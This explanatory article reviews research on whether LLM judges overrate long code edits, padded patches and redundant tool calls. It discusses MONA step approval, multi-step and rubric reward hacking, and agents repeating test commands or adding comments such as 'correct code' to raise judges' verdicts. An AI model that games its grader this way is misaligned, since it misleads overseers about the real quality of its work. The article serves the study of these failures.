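# Length and thoroughness bias in judge ratings of code edits and tool calls

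## How a judge rates an agent's steps, and what length bias is

A judge is a language model that grades another language model's work, either by scoring one piece or by picking the better of two. Researchers and AI companies use judges to compare models and to supply the reward in training, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. One known fault of judges is length bias, which means giving work a higher rating because of its size alone. Most of what researchers know about length bias comes from chat answers, but judges now also grade agents, which are models that edit code, run commands and look things up. If a judge overrates size in an agent's work, an agent trained on its ratings may learn to write bloated edits and run unnecessary checks.

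Suppose two agents fix the same small bug in a web shop's code. The function that computes a customer's average order crashes for customers who have never ordered anything, because it divides by zero. The first agent adds three lines that count the orders, check whether the count is zero, and return zero if it is. It runs the test suite once, everything passes, and it stops. The second agent writes the same three lines, but also adds log messages, a comment above each line, a block that catches any error the function might raise, and five new tests. It runs the test suite, everything passes, and it runs the suite twice more without changing anything.

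Both agents fixed the bug. The second agent's diff (the lines an edit adds, removes or changes) is many times longer, and some of the extra length is useful. For example, the test with an empty order list will catch the bug if somebody reintroduces it. The comment reading "return zero" above a line that returns zero is padding, because it does nothing for the task. The last two test runs are redundant checks, because no likely result would change what the agent should do next.

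### What the judge sees and what it returns

To rate one of these actions, the judge typically gets the task, the earlier actions and their results, the action the agent proposes, and grading instructions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for a Gemini model that grades an agent's tests for small Python problems. For each test, the judge must work out what the function should return and compare that with the test's expected output. A test with valid input and the right expected output earns 1 point, a test with only one of the two earns 0.3, and the grade is the average. Adding a sixth test as good as the first five therefore doesn't change the grade. When a judge gives one overall grade for quality instead, no averaging rule prevents the extra test from raising it.

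The score can also come directly from the model's probabilities. Developers train process reward models to score the intermediate steps of a solution, usually in mathematics. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, and the score is the probability it assigns to a plus sign rather than a minus sign.

In pointwise rating, the judge scores one action by itself; in pairwise rating, it sees two actions and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs in pairwise rating grows with the square of the number of candidates, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

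The choice between pairwise and pointwise rating affects length bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chat answers, had a model rewrite the losing answer in wordier form, and asked the judge again. On average across four open models, the rewrite changed the verdict in 35.2% of cases under pairwise rating and 9.25% under pointwise rating. Part of that gap may come from the scale. Pointwise judges gave equally good answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, which could reflect either a lack of bias or a coarse scale. In the experiments of *The Comparative Trap* (2024), pairwise rating did better than pointwise rating on ordinary chat questions but worse on a set of questions whose bad answers have surface appeal.

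A second choice is whether to rate each step or the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps and what the tools returned. A trajectory judge considers the fixed bug and all three test runs together, while a step judge rates one action at a time, so someone has to decide how to combine the step ratings. Suppose a judge gives these invented ratings: 0.9 to the edit, 0.8 to the first test run, 0.7 to each of the two repeat runs and 0.8 to stopping. If the ratings are added, the trajectory without repeats scores 2.5 and the one with repeats scores 3.9, even though the judge rated the repeats lowest. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues follow earlier work in using the lowest step score as the trajectory's score. Under that rule, the repeats lower the score from 0.8 to 0.7, and no extra step can raise it. Much of a judge's apparent preference for extra checks could therefore come from how the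 step ratings are combined.

### Step approval

Agents learn from ratings through reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely the more reward it brings. Ordinarily the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

with later rewards sometimes discounted. The second term is where foresight comes from. It also lets an agent learn schemes that take several steps, such as writing tests that are correct but trivially easy and then collecting the reward for passing them. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, and they designed MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, to take away the incentive for it. (In their three test environments it did.) The MONA agent maximises only

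rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first part is the reward the action earns immediately. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count toward this one.

Step approval is a reward equal to the rating of a single step, given without waiting for the outcome. The overseer who gives the rating can be a person or a language model. The blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, distinguishes "foresight-via-reward" from "foresight-via-optimization". In the first, the overseer looks ahead and rewards actions that seem useful. In the second, training reinforces actions that turned out to work. MONA keeps only the first, so the approval must not depend on the real consequences of the action. If the overseer grades a step by how the task turned out, the method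 becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same incentives. In the comments, Shah allows one exception for agents that operate a computer, where he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of the action to avoid silly mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or when the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account. They advise designers to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. In the bug fix, the whole edit is naturally one step, and each test run is a separate step.

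The method depends heavily on the judge's sense of which steps are valuable. The judge's approval can be written as the true future value of an action plus an error. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with no error, the short-sighted agent is optimal if approval equals the value an optimal agent could still get after the action. If approval instead reflects an expert's prospects, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With an error, the agent maximises value plus error. If the error grows with the size of a diff, the agent chooses a long bug fix over a short one as soon as the added error exceeds any value lost through the extra lines, and no later outcome enters that step's reward to correct the choice. An outcome reward for passing the tests would be the same for both fixes, since both pass.

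The error could plausibly run in that direction, because the judge has to predict how an edit will turn out from how it looks. Careful programmers often write comments, tests and error handling, so these are fair evidence that the edit will work out well, until an agent learns that they take little effort to produce.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, and their analysis of incentives shows that the agent still gains by influencing the approval. They also do not recommend the method for today's systems. In the blog post, they argue that single-step hacks are the milder problem, more likely to lead to useless behaviour than to danger. When a reader asked whether the training would just produce actions that look good to the judges and accomplish little, Shah replied that he expected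 "a somewhat inefficient agent", since the overseer might approve a click on the wrong link but would then approve going back. That seems right for a wrong click but is less convincing for an overlong edit, because a judge that overrated the extra lines has no reason to approve of deleting them.

MONA handles repeated checks better than summing the ratings does. It doesn't add ratings across steps, so the agent has no reason to take extra steps just to raise a total. The agent learns to run the tests a third time only if the judge rates another run above stopping.

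### Length bias in chat answers

In an early test of judges in 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 chat answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original so that every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, as judges, each rated the longer answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

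The same year, Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied how such ratings affect training in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained a model on long-form question answering against a reward model, a scorer fitted to human preferences. Answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average, and among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then trained a model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. This model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the real reward model. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, however, about half of the gain was unrelated to length. Benchmark designers responded with statistical corrections, as in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

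Newer judges no longer all lean the same way on length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12, a margin of six verdicts out of 50. When the shorter answer was truncated, so that the longer one was more complete, all five models picked the longer one at least 88% of the time. So some judges can distinguish padding from useful content, at least in prose.

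### What the extra length carries

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked what it is about long answers that wins. Their measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which a judge ranks an answer above a reference answer. They propose that the quality Q a judge perceives in an answer z to a question x has two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

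D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question). It tends to grow with length.

They tested the two parts, desirability and information, separately on the 805 questions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4 was the judge and its ordinary answers were the reference, so an unchanged answer scores 50%. First they varied desirability and held information roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the reference, as did illogical and toxic ones. When they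 then varied information and left desirability alone, concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed answers 66%.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in fixed length ranges. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 47% at 355 words, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913, even though measured information was still rising. They attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. Reward model scores followed a similar trend, rising from an average of 1.2 across ten models for concise answers to 3.2 for ordinary ones and 4.1 for detailed ones.

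The formula is a hypothesis that the experiments support only broadly, and they don't show that the two parts simply add. It is also debatable how much of this is bias, because human graders in the same study preferred the detailed answers almost as strongly, with win rates of 11% for concise and 62% for detailed. Bias is clearer where the question did not need the information. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge chose an answer of several hundred words, while the human graders chose the short one.

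The decomposition predicts that a judge of this kind will mark down the two repeat test runs in the bug fix because, like the pasted answer, they add nothing new. The log messages, the error handling and the five tests are new material, so they should raise the rating unless the judge recognises that the task did not call for them.

### Length bias as a cause

It is easier to show that long answers get high scores than to show that length is the reason. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 generally picked the longer of two answers, but cautions that this alone does not prove length bias, because the longer answers may have been better. The problem is worse with code. Hard tasks need bigger edits, and a competent agent may well write more tests, so size and rating can rise together even when the judge is fair.

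The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two ratings of the same action:

length bias = the average of R(s, a⁺) − R(s, a),

where R is the rating, a is the action, and a⁺ is the same action with padding that leaves its usefulness unchanged. A correlation compares different actions: the average rating of long ones minus the average rating of short ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how far apart the two can be. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer or shorter, which raises a problem of its own, since the rewriter also fixes typos and smooths the style. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Instead of comparing the original with its rewrite, they compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, back to the original length class, so that both sides have had the same polish. On several leading reward models the effect of length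 came out much smaller than the plain comparison suggested, and the authors conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The method does assume that the polish is the same in both directions and simply adds to the score.

The closest evidence on step ratings points the other way. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by duplication or wordy paraphrase, keeping meaning and correctness fixed, and found that the process reward model scored the longer versions higher. They describe a step as affecting its score through both its correctness and its length, and define length bias as the effect through length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes a concern that paraphrasing also changes fluency and style, so it does not isolate length perfectly.

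Requiring no difference between the ratings of the padded and unpadded fixes is a lenient standard for such a test. Someone has to read and maintain the extra code, so a judge that took that work into account would rate the padded fix slightly lower.

### Where actions differ from prose

Because code edits can be executed, researchers can check whether a block of the diff is needed by removing it, running the tests, and seeing whether anything breaks. They can't do this with the prose of a chat answer. The check can miss useful parts of an edit, since removing a helpful comment breaks nothing.

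Because an agent's steps are executed, it is also harder to make them longer without changing how useful they are. The catch-all error block in the long bug fix can hide a different failure, such as a corrupted order record, that would otherwise have stopped the program and alerted someone. A judge that rates the block highly because it looks like harmless caution may be overrating a defect. Comments are the cleanest padding for an experiment because they don't change how the program runs, though they can still affect a person or model who reads the code later.

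Tool calls, an agent's requests to run something outside itself, are even less like prose. Each one takes time and often costs money, and some have side effects. A test suite may write to a database, and a search may send a customer's name to another company. The length of a call also doesn't show how useful it is. Suppose an agent tests the same fix three times with the same short command. It learns from the first run whether the fix works, but it learns nothing from the third unless the tests are unreliable. The third run is redundant because of the earlier ones, so a judge that looks mainly at the proposed action will give all three the same rating.

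## Four views of what judges reward and why agents do too much

Researchers disagree about why agents write long edits and run needless checks, and about how much judges contribute. Their arguments fall into four views. The visible-effort view is that judges overrate work that looks careful, so agents learn to look careful. The small-change view is that judges of code mostly ignore padding or mark it down. The useful-extras view is that much of the additional work has real value, and a judge that rates it higher may be right. The outcome-reward view is that the excess comes mainly from rewards that don't penalize tool calls or lines of code. Few researchers fully hold any one view, and several offer an argument for one and a finding that supports another.

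### Judges reward visible effort

Developers often use a judge when they cannot assess code by running it. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges used where tests are incomplete and people cannot review everything. In agent systems, the judge may rank candidate patches, choose tools and decide when to stop before anyone compiles or runs the code. Such a judge has to trace the logic line by line to find out whether the average-order function handles a customer with no orders, but it can spot comments, error handling and tests at a glance. If it traces the logic badly, those signs of care may decide the rating. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that judges could mistake even unused variables, redundant loops and uncalled functions for thoroughness.

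Checklists, which researchers call rubrics, also encourage agents to do too much. The judge decides whether the work satisfies each item, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied items. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics favour adding things, because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might become bloated, tangential or subtly false. In the medical and science rubrics they examined, about 90% of the weight went to items that are satisfied when something is present. A rubric for a bug fix could easily be similar, because its author would think to require a test of the empty case but probably not to forbid a third run of the test suite.

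According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which deals mainly with medical consultations, adding up the items is itself a weakness. Each item adds the same number of points however hard it is to satisfy, so the right decision about an emergency can count as much as a reminder to drink water, which takes almost no effort to include. Recommending a needless high-risk test doesn't lower the score, because no item forbids it.

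The argument also applies to code. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to five items: the function returns zero for a customer without orders, existing behaviour stays the same, a test covers the new case, a comment explains it, and errors go to the log. A three-line fix that meets only the first two scores 0.4. An edit that returns the wrong value for that customer but meets the other four scores 0.8.

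Judges can treat a tool call itself as a sign of effort. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the term "effort bias" for a judge's preference for an agent that makes unnecessary calls over one that answers directly. They attribute this bias to a learned rule of thumb that more tool use means more help.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could exploit a judge through redundant checks alone. The paper's training system rewards an agent for completing the stages of a workflow, and a judge decides whether some of the conditions are met. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retry, the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The system therefore includes programs that detect and penalise repeated and do-nothing commands. These programs never give a positive reward,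 so the agent cannot earn reward by exploiting them.

Judges are also more likely to be blamed for rejecting a useful step than for approving a pointless one. Nobody notices an unnecessary test run that breaks nothing, but rejecting a run that would have caught a fault is plainly a mistake once the fault ships. People who write grading instructions have the same reason to be cautious. Step approval makes the problem worse because each extra run is rated separately and seems minor on its own. This is an argument from incentives rather than a finding, but it would apply even to a judge with no preference for length.

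### Judges ignore or punish padding in code

Brevity matters more in code review than in chat answers. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites research showing that reviewers favour small, focused changes, that larger changes take longer to review, and that the size of a change predicts defects. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and discussion about code, so they may well have learned the preference for small changes. If so, the length bias measured in chat answers need not carry over to code edits.

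Padding may also be easier to recognise in code. A reader can see that nothing calls a function, or that a log message doesn't fix a wrong calculation, while a superfluous paragraph in an essay has no such clear sign. Moon and colleagues also allow that one judge could treat complexity as thoroughness and another as noise, and their experiments found effects in both directions. Soumik found that chat judges leaned different ways depending on the model family, and advises people to test their own judge rather than assume a direction.

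Rubrics can penalize size. Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes a judge that scores patches against a weighted list of requirements written for each task. Some requirements cover whether the patch stays within its intended scope. When the company added logging and error handling to failed patches, scores fell, mostly on the scope requirements. So a rubric writer can correct the bias towards rewarding what is present.

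*Eat Your Precision* (2026) recounts an earlier correction of this kind. The developers of a checklist training method saw wordy preambles appear, and added general criteria against excessive or off-topic content. *Eat Your Precision* itself builds the correction into the reward. Recall is the share of the required points that an answer covers, and precision is the share of its content that is both needed and correct. The reward combines them as

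F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose a bug fix does everything the task requires, but the task needs only three of its ten blocks. Recall is 1, precision is 0.3, and with β = 1 the score is 0.46. Deleting the other seven blocks raises it to 1.

This case has a gap, though, because adding extras to a finished patch is different from writing the whole patch in a thorough style. Faros AI's judge still gave higher scores to failed patches that resembled a careful engineer's work, which is the "effort halo" of the title. The company ruled out comments and logging as the cause. It concluded that the overall structure of the code was probably responsible, and that anyone who wanted the higher scores would have to reproduce another system's complete coding style. That would be hard for a person editing a patch, but reinforcement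 learning could perhaps do it, since it can change an agent's whole way of writing.

### Much of the extra is worth having

Rating larger edits higher is a fault only if the added material is worth less than the rating implies. Goel and colleagues point out that a patch's size does not show what the extra edits are or whether they are needed. On one of their two benchmarks, most of the extras were tests, and the agents' tests caught some deliberately inserted bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. An outcome reward for passing the current tests gives no credit for a test that guards against later mistakes, such as the one with an empty order list. A judge can give credit for such a test, and the longer edit's higher rating would then be justified.

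The same argument casts doubt on identifying waste by removing blocks and rerunning the tests, because tests cover only part of what a program should do. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of blocks that can be removed without failing the tests as an upper limit on the true excess, since some of those blocks may still serve the developer's purpose.

Extra work late in a run can also help or hurt. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry on after their own tests pass, and found that the later work sometimes repairs the patch and sometimes breaks it. Some of this persistence is sensible, because a patch can pass the tests an agent happens to run and still be wrong.

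Still, whether an extra is worth having depends on who has to maintain it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers expect precise edits and, in chats about code, prefer shorter explanations than judges do. A judge may correctly see some value in an extra that the people who asked for the edit don't want.

### What one more check is worth

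For checks, simple arithmetic shows where usefulness ends. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, observe that writing and running a test costs something, but typically less than running buggy code. Take some invented numbers for the bug fix. A fault is present with probability 0.2, a check finds an existing fault with probability 0.7, a shipped fault costs 20, and a check costs 1. Assume also that the check never raises a false alarm and that repairing a fault costs nothing once the agent has found it. Then

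worth of a check = probability of a fault × probability of finding it × cost of shipping it.

The first check is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × 20 = 2.8, well above its cost.

If the check passes, a fault becomes less likely. The chance that there was a fault and the check missed it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the chance that there was no fault is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a pass is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8), or about 0.07. A second, independent check that is equally good at finding faults, such as running the function on a copy of real customer records, is then worth 0.07 × 0.7 × 20, or about 0.98, just under its cost. Repeating the first test exactly is worth nothing if the same code always gives the same result, because the test is certain to pass again.

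| Check | Probability of a fault beforehand | Worth | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run of the tests | 0.20 | 2.80 | +1.80 |
| Second, independent check | 0.07 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Exact repeat of the first run | 0.07 | 0 | −1.00 |

The decision on the independent check is close. If the initial fault probability were 0.21 instead of 0.2, the check would be worth 1.03, and the agent should run it. If the loss from a shipped fault is 200, as it might be in code that handles payments, the first three independent checks are worth running, but the fourth, worth about 0.94, narrowly is not. The exact repeat is worth nothing, however large the loss.

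A judge that ignores cost approves all three, because the first two have positive worth and the repeat does no harm. Other errors can raise the ratings further. A judge that mistakes the repeat for a new, independent check would credit it with 0.98. A judge that also overlooks the earlier pass would credit every run with 2.8.

Ding and colleagues find the best policy for a simplified version of the problem. A prize lies in one of several boxes. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent should commit once its probability for some box exceeds γ (90% if γ = 0.9), and otherwise check the most likely box.

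Applying such a rule to real work requires deciding how much a failure matters. Yang and colleagues define the utility of a run as the value of a solved task minus the cost of the run, but they report quality and cost separately rather than choose one value for a solved task. A judge cannot avoid this choice, because whenever it rates another check above or below stopping, it implicitly decides how much a shipped fault matters.

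### The excess comes from elsewhere in training

A reward can leave out cost without any judge being involved. Many agents learn to use tools from outcome rewards that depend only on whether the final result is correct, however many calls it took. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, argue that this alone encourages overuse. In their model, a tool call is justified only if

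ΔP > (λ / R) × ΔC.

Here ΔP is the increase in the probability of a correct result, R is the reward for a correct result, ΔC is the extra cost of the call, and λ is the weight of cost in the reward.

Under this rule, with the bug fix's values of R = 20, ΔC = 1 and λ = 1, a check is justified only if it raises the chance of shipping sound code by more than 0.05. The first check raises it by 0.14. The second, independent check raises it by about 0.049, just below the threshold. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, which lowers the threshold to zero. Even a tenth independent check is then justified, since it still finds the occasional fault. Zeng and colleagues call this "rational overuse", and in their experiments on mathematics problems the number of tool calls grew as outcome-reward training went on.

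The argument does not explain exact repeats, because they add nothing to the chance of success even when calls are free. Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause that may fit better. They find that models underestimate what they already know and trust tools too much, so an agent may expect a call to help when it won't.

An outcome reward doesn't explain padding in the code either, since it gives the agent no reason to include or omit a comment above each line. The habit has to come from some other part of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, suggests two candidates. One is training on human preferences, where Singhal and colleagues found that most of the gain in reward for chat answers came from length. The other is a flaw in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.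 According to the review, neither line of research looked at code quality directly, and there is no known direct measurement of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

Agents can also do extra work because their instructions ask for it. Yang and colleagues note that the prompt of mini-SWE-agent, one of the two coding agents they studied, explicitly asks the model to test edge cases before finishing.

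None of this fully rules out judges as a cause of the excess. The reward model in preference training is itself a kind of judge, so a bias toward length could carry over from chat ratings to code before any judge has rated an edit. Step approval removes the outcome from the reward, but developers may well apply it to a model that has already gone through outcome training. If the excess comes from that earlier stage, an accurate judge would help to train it away, while a biased one would preserve it or make it worse.

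### Where the views part

Padding should raise a judge's rating if the visible-effort view is right, but not if the small-change view is right. An experiment that only adds padding to finished edits may miss the effect of a thorough style that runs through the whole edit. The effect of padding could also differ between edits and tool calls, because programmers have a strong norm against large diffs but no comparable norm against rerunning tests.

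A judge with a measurable length bias may do little damage if most of the extra work it favours is useful, but it does much more if most of that work is waste. Whether the work is useful will vary with the stakes, since a check that is wasteful for an internal report may be worthwhile for payment code.

Training may amplify the bias. A judge that slightly overrates padding might do no harm when it ranks finished patches, but an agent in training tries many variations and repeats whatever earned more. The effect also depends on how the reward is calculated. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that learned mathematics from rewards for individual steps. When the average step score counted towards the reward, the models broke simple operations into needless sub-steps. Under a formula that divided the reward by the number of steps, they squeezed whole solutions into a single step.

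Agents may write bloated edits, and judges may rate them highly, without the ratings being the cause. The most informative experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on outcomes and the other on a judge's step ratings, then compare the size of their edits and the number of redundant checks. If the copy trained on outcomes wrote edits just as large and ran as many redundant checks, correcting the judge would not be enough to solve the problem.

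## Does added code or commentary raise the rating of an edit?

Added code or commentary raises the rating in some experiments, but lowers it or makes no difference in others. Researchers have enlarged programs and patches without changing how they work, then asked judges to rate them again. One older judge accepted many more wrong programs when they contained a lot of unused code. Another gave patches lower scores after researchers added log messages and error handling. The judges' different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

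### Unused functions in small programs

Moon and colleagues ran the most direct test of padding. They collected programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests in five programming languages. Each language had 200 problems, each with one correct program and one that gave wrong answers. The researchers removed all comments, then inserted a dummy function at the top of each program that solves a different contest problem and is never called. The judge read the problem and the program, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the program was correct. Since the dummy function never runs, it should not affect the verdict.

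Adding a single dummy function had no consistent effect. GPT-4o mostly became harsher. In Python, the share of correct programs it recognised as correct fell from 84.7% to 77.7%, while the share of wrong programs it caught rose from 63.1% to 67.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly became more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B became harsher in some languages and more lenient in others. Across all judges and languages, accuracy changed by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

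Larger amounts of padding had a clearer effect. Moon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python programs with up to eight dummy functions, which made the programs about six times as long. Its accuracy on correct programs rose from 79.7% to 89.3%, and its accuracy on wrong programs fell from 63.5% to 46.7%. The same results can be expressed as the share of programs the judge accepted:

| Dummy functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
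|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.2% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.3% |

The judge became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. It also became somewhat worse at telling them apart, as the gap between their acceptance rates shrank from 43 points to 36. The trend was not perfectly steady, since six functions led to more wrong acceptances than eight.

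There are at least two possible explanations. The judge may treat a lot of competent-looking code as a sign of a competent programmer. Or the extra functions may distract it, so that it finds fewer faults, real or imagined, in the rest of the code. An agent in training would gain from padding either way, but the remedies differ. If distraction is the cause, removing unused code before the judge reads the program should help.

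Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their dummy functions make the code both longer and apparently more complex, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating length by replacing the variable names in the Python programs with random letters, using names from 1 to 48 letters long. Gemini 2.0 Flash was harsher with one-letter names than with the original names. With names of two or more letters it was more lenient than with the originals, and it became more lenient as the names got longer. A random 48-letter name carries no more meaning than a random two-letter one, and the program's structure stays the same, so the increase in leniency is hard to attribute to anything but length. Human reviewers would probably find the long names harder to read.

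One attempted remedy, having the judge write test cases and assess the program against them before giving its verdict, didn't help much. With this step, adding one dummy function raised the acceptance of correct programs by 4.0 points instead of 1.9, and of wrong programs by 5.2 points instead of 6.7. The judge's average accuracy on unpadded programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

All six judges in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, several generations behind the models available in late 2026. The experiments with many dummy functions and long names also tested only one of the six judges, in one language. These experiments show that a judge can reward unused code, but not that current judges do.

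*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 changed its verdict on 21% of Java programs and 36% of Python programs after rewrites that preserved their behaviour. Fewer than a fifth of the rewrites added useless code. GPT-4 had also called all the original programs correct, so its verdicts could only change to incorrect. The results show that the verdicts were unstable, but not whether padding makes a favourable verdict more or less likely.

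### Comments

The effect of a comment seems to depend more on what it says than on its length. Moon and colleagues put the words "correct code" at the top of each program. In Python, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate by 8.4 points for correct programs and 11.7 points for wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the increases were 34.3 and 25.4 points. Comments suggesting that the author was a beginner made judges harsher in 95% of cases. These comments add almost nothing to a program's length, so their effect is not length bias, although an agent could also learn to write comments that raise its ratings.

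Faros AI found no such effect when it scored failed patches from 0 to 1 against its rubrics. Adding neutral comments, or comments that repeated the task's wording, changed the average score by about −0.009. Adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the agents' own comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was statistically significant. Both studies added comments that vouched for the code, so the type of comment alone can't explain their disagreement, and the judges, the instructions or the code must also matter.

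Comments seem to carry a little information about whether code is correct, so a judge that gives them some weight is not necessarily wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a contest problem, with and without the comments. Removing the comments from both solutions lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, and ten of the 12 judges did worse. However, in the 2026 version of the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues report that misleading comments and changes to variable names made judges' verdicts unstable.

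Zhao and colleagues changed only how the prompt described the code. The judge chose between two solutions, and a note called the first "an extended, highly detailed response" and the second concise. On code generation tasks, the note made Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B less likely to choose the solution it called long, the opposite of a preference for length. When the first solution was correct, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's fell from 61.0% to 30.4%. When the first solution was wrong, their accuracy rose to 80.2% and 72.1%, respectively.

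The paper reports a similar drop for a GPT model, but those figures probably contain an error. Across all 11 kinds of note and all three tasks, the change in GPT's overall accuracy equals the change for Qwen3-4B to two decimal places, which two different models would not produce by chance. That leaves only two small open models as evidence for the drop. The note is also an imperfect test of length bias, because programmers use "concise" as a compliment. A judge could prefer code described as concise and still be biased toward code that is actually longer.

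### Logging and error handling in patches

Faros AI audited the judge used in a service it sells, which compares coding models on a company's past work. It looked at failed patches because a high score for a patch that doesn't work is more likely to be a mistake. On 217 tasks, the judge's average score for failed patches ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across models. Among patches that passed none of the tests, the highest average was 0.86, for a model that solved only 16% of the tasks overall.

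The models that the judge overrated also tended to write code that looked more thorough. Overrating had a correlation of +0.71 with logging, +0.54 with error handling, +0.50 with comment lines, +0.36 with the number of files changed and +0.32 with helper functions. The company appears to have calculated these figures across only seven models, so even the +0.71 correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

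The company then tested whether the additions themselves raised scores. It had a model add about nine lines of logging, four error-handling blocks and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, without changing the faulty logic. The average score fell by 0.05, mostly on the rubric items about scope. Scores also fell by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 for Go. Scores fell more when the additions were larger, and scores for a control group of unchanged patches hardly changed.

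The correlation and the experiment can both be right because they compare different things. Suppose one model splits the average-order function into small, well-named parts and also logs what it does, while another writes a single block without logs. Both patches fail, but the judge prefers the first because it is better organised. If this pattern holds across many patches, logging will correlate with high scores. But adding log messages to the second model's patch won't raise its score, because that doesn't reorganise the code.

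Logging was also too rare to explain the difference between models, since it appeared in only about 3% of the failed patches. Even if log messages had raised the score of each of those patches by 0.2, the average would have risen by only 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models was 0.19.

Faros AI's best evidence that overall style is responsible is that failed patches by the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.68 with one agent program and 0.47 with another. But an agent program also determines which files the model reads and whether it tests its work, so one program's failed patches may have been closer to a solution.

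The padding experiment is better evidence because it compares each patch with a padded copy of itself, but it has limits. Every patch in it had failed, whereas an agent in training would often pad a working fix, like the second agent in the web shop. Some of the penalty may also be fair, since a broad error-handling block can hide other failures. The result comes from a company testing its own product, and no academic group appears to have repeated the experiment on patches.

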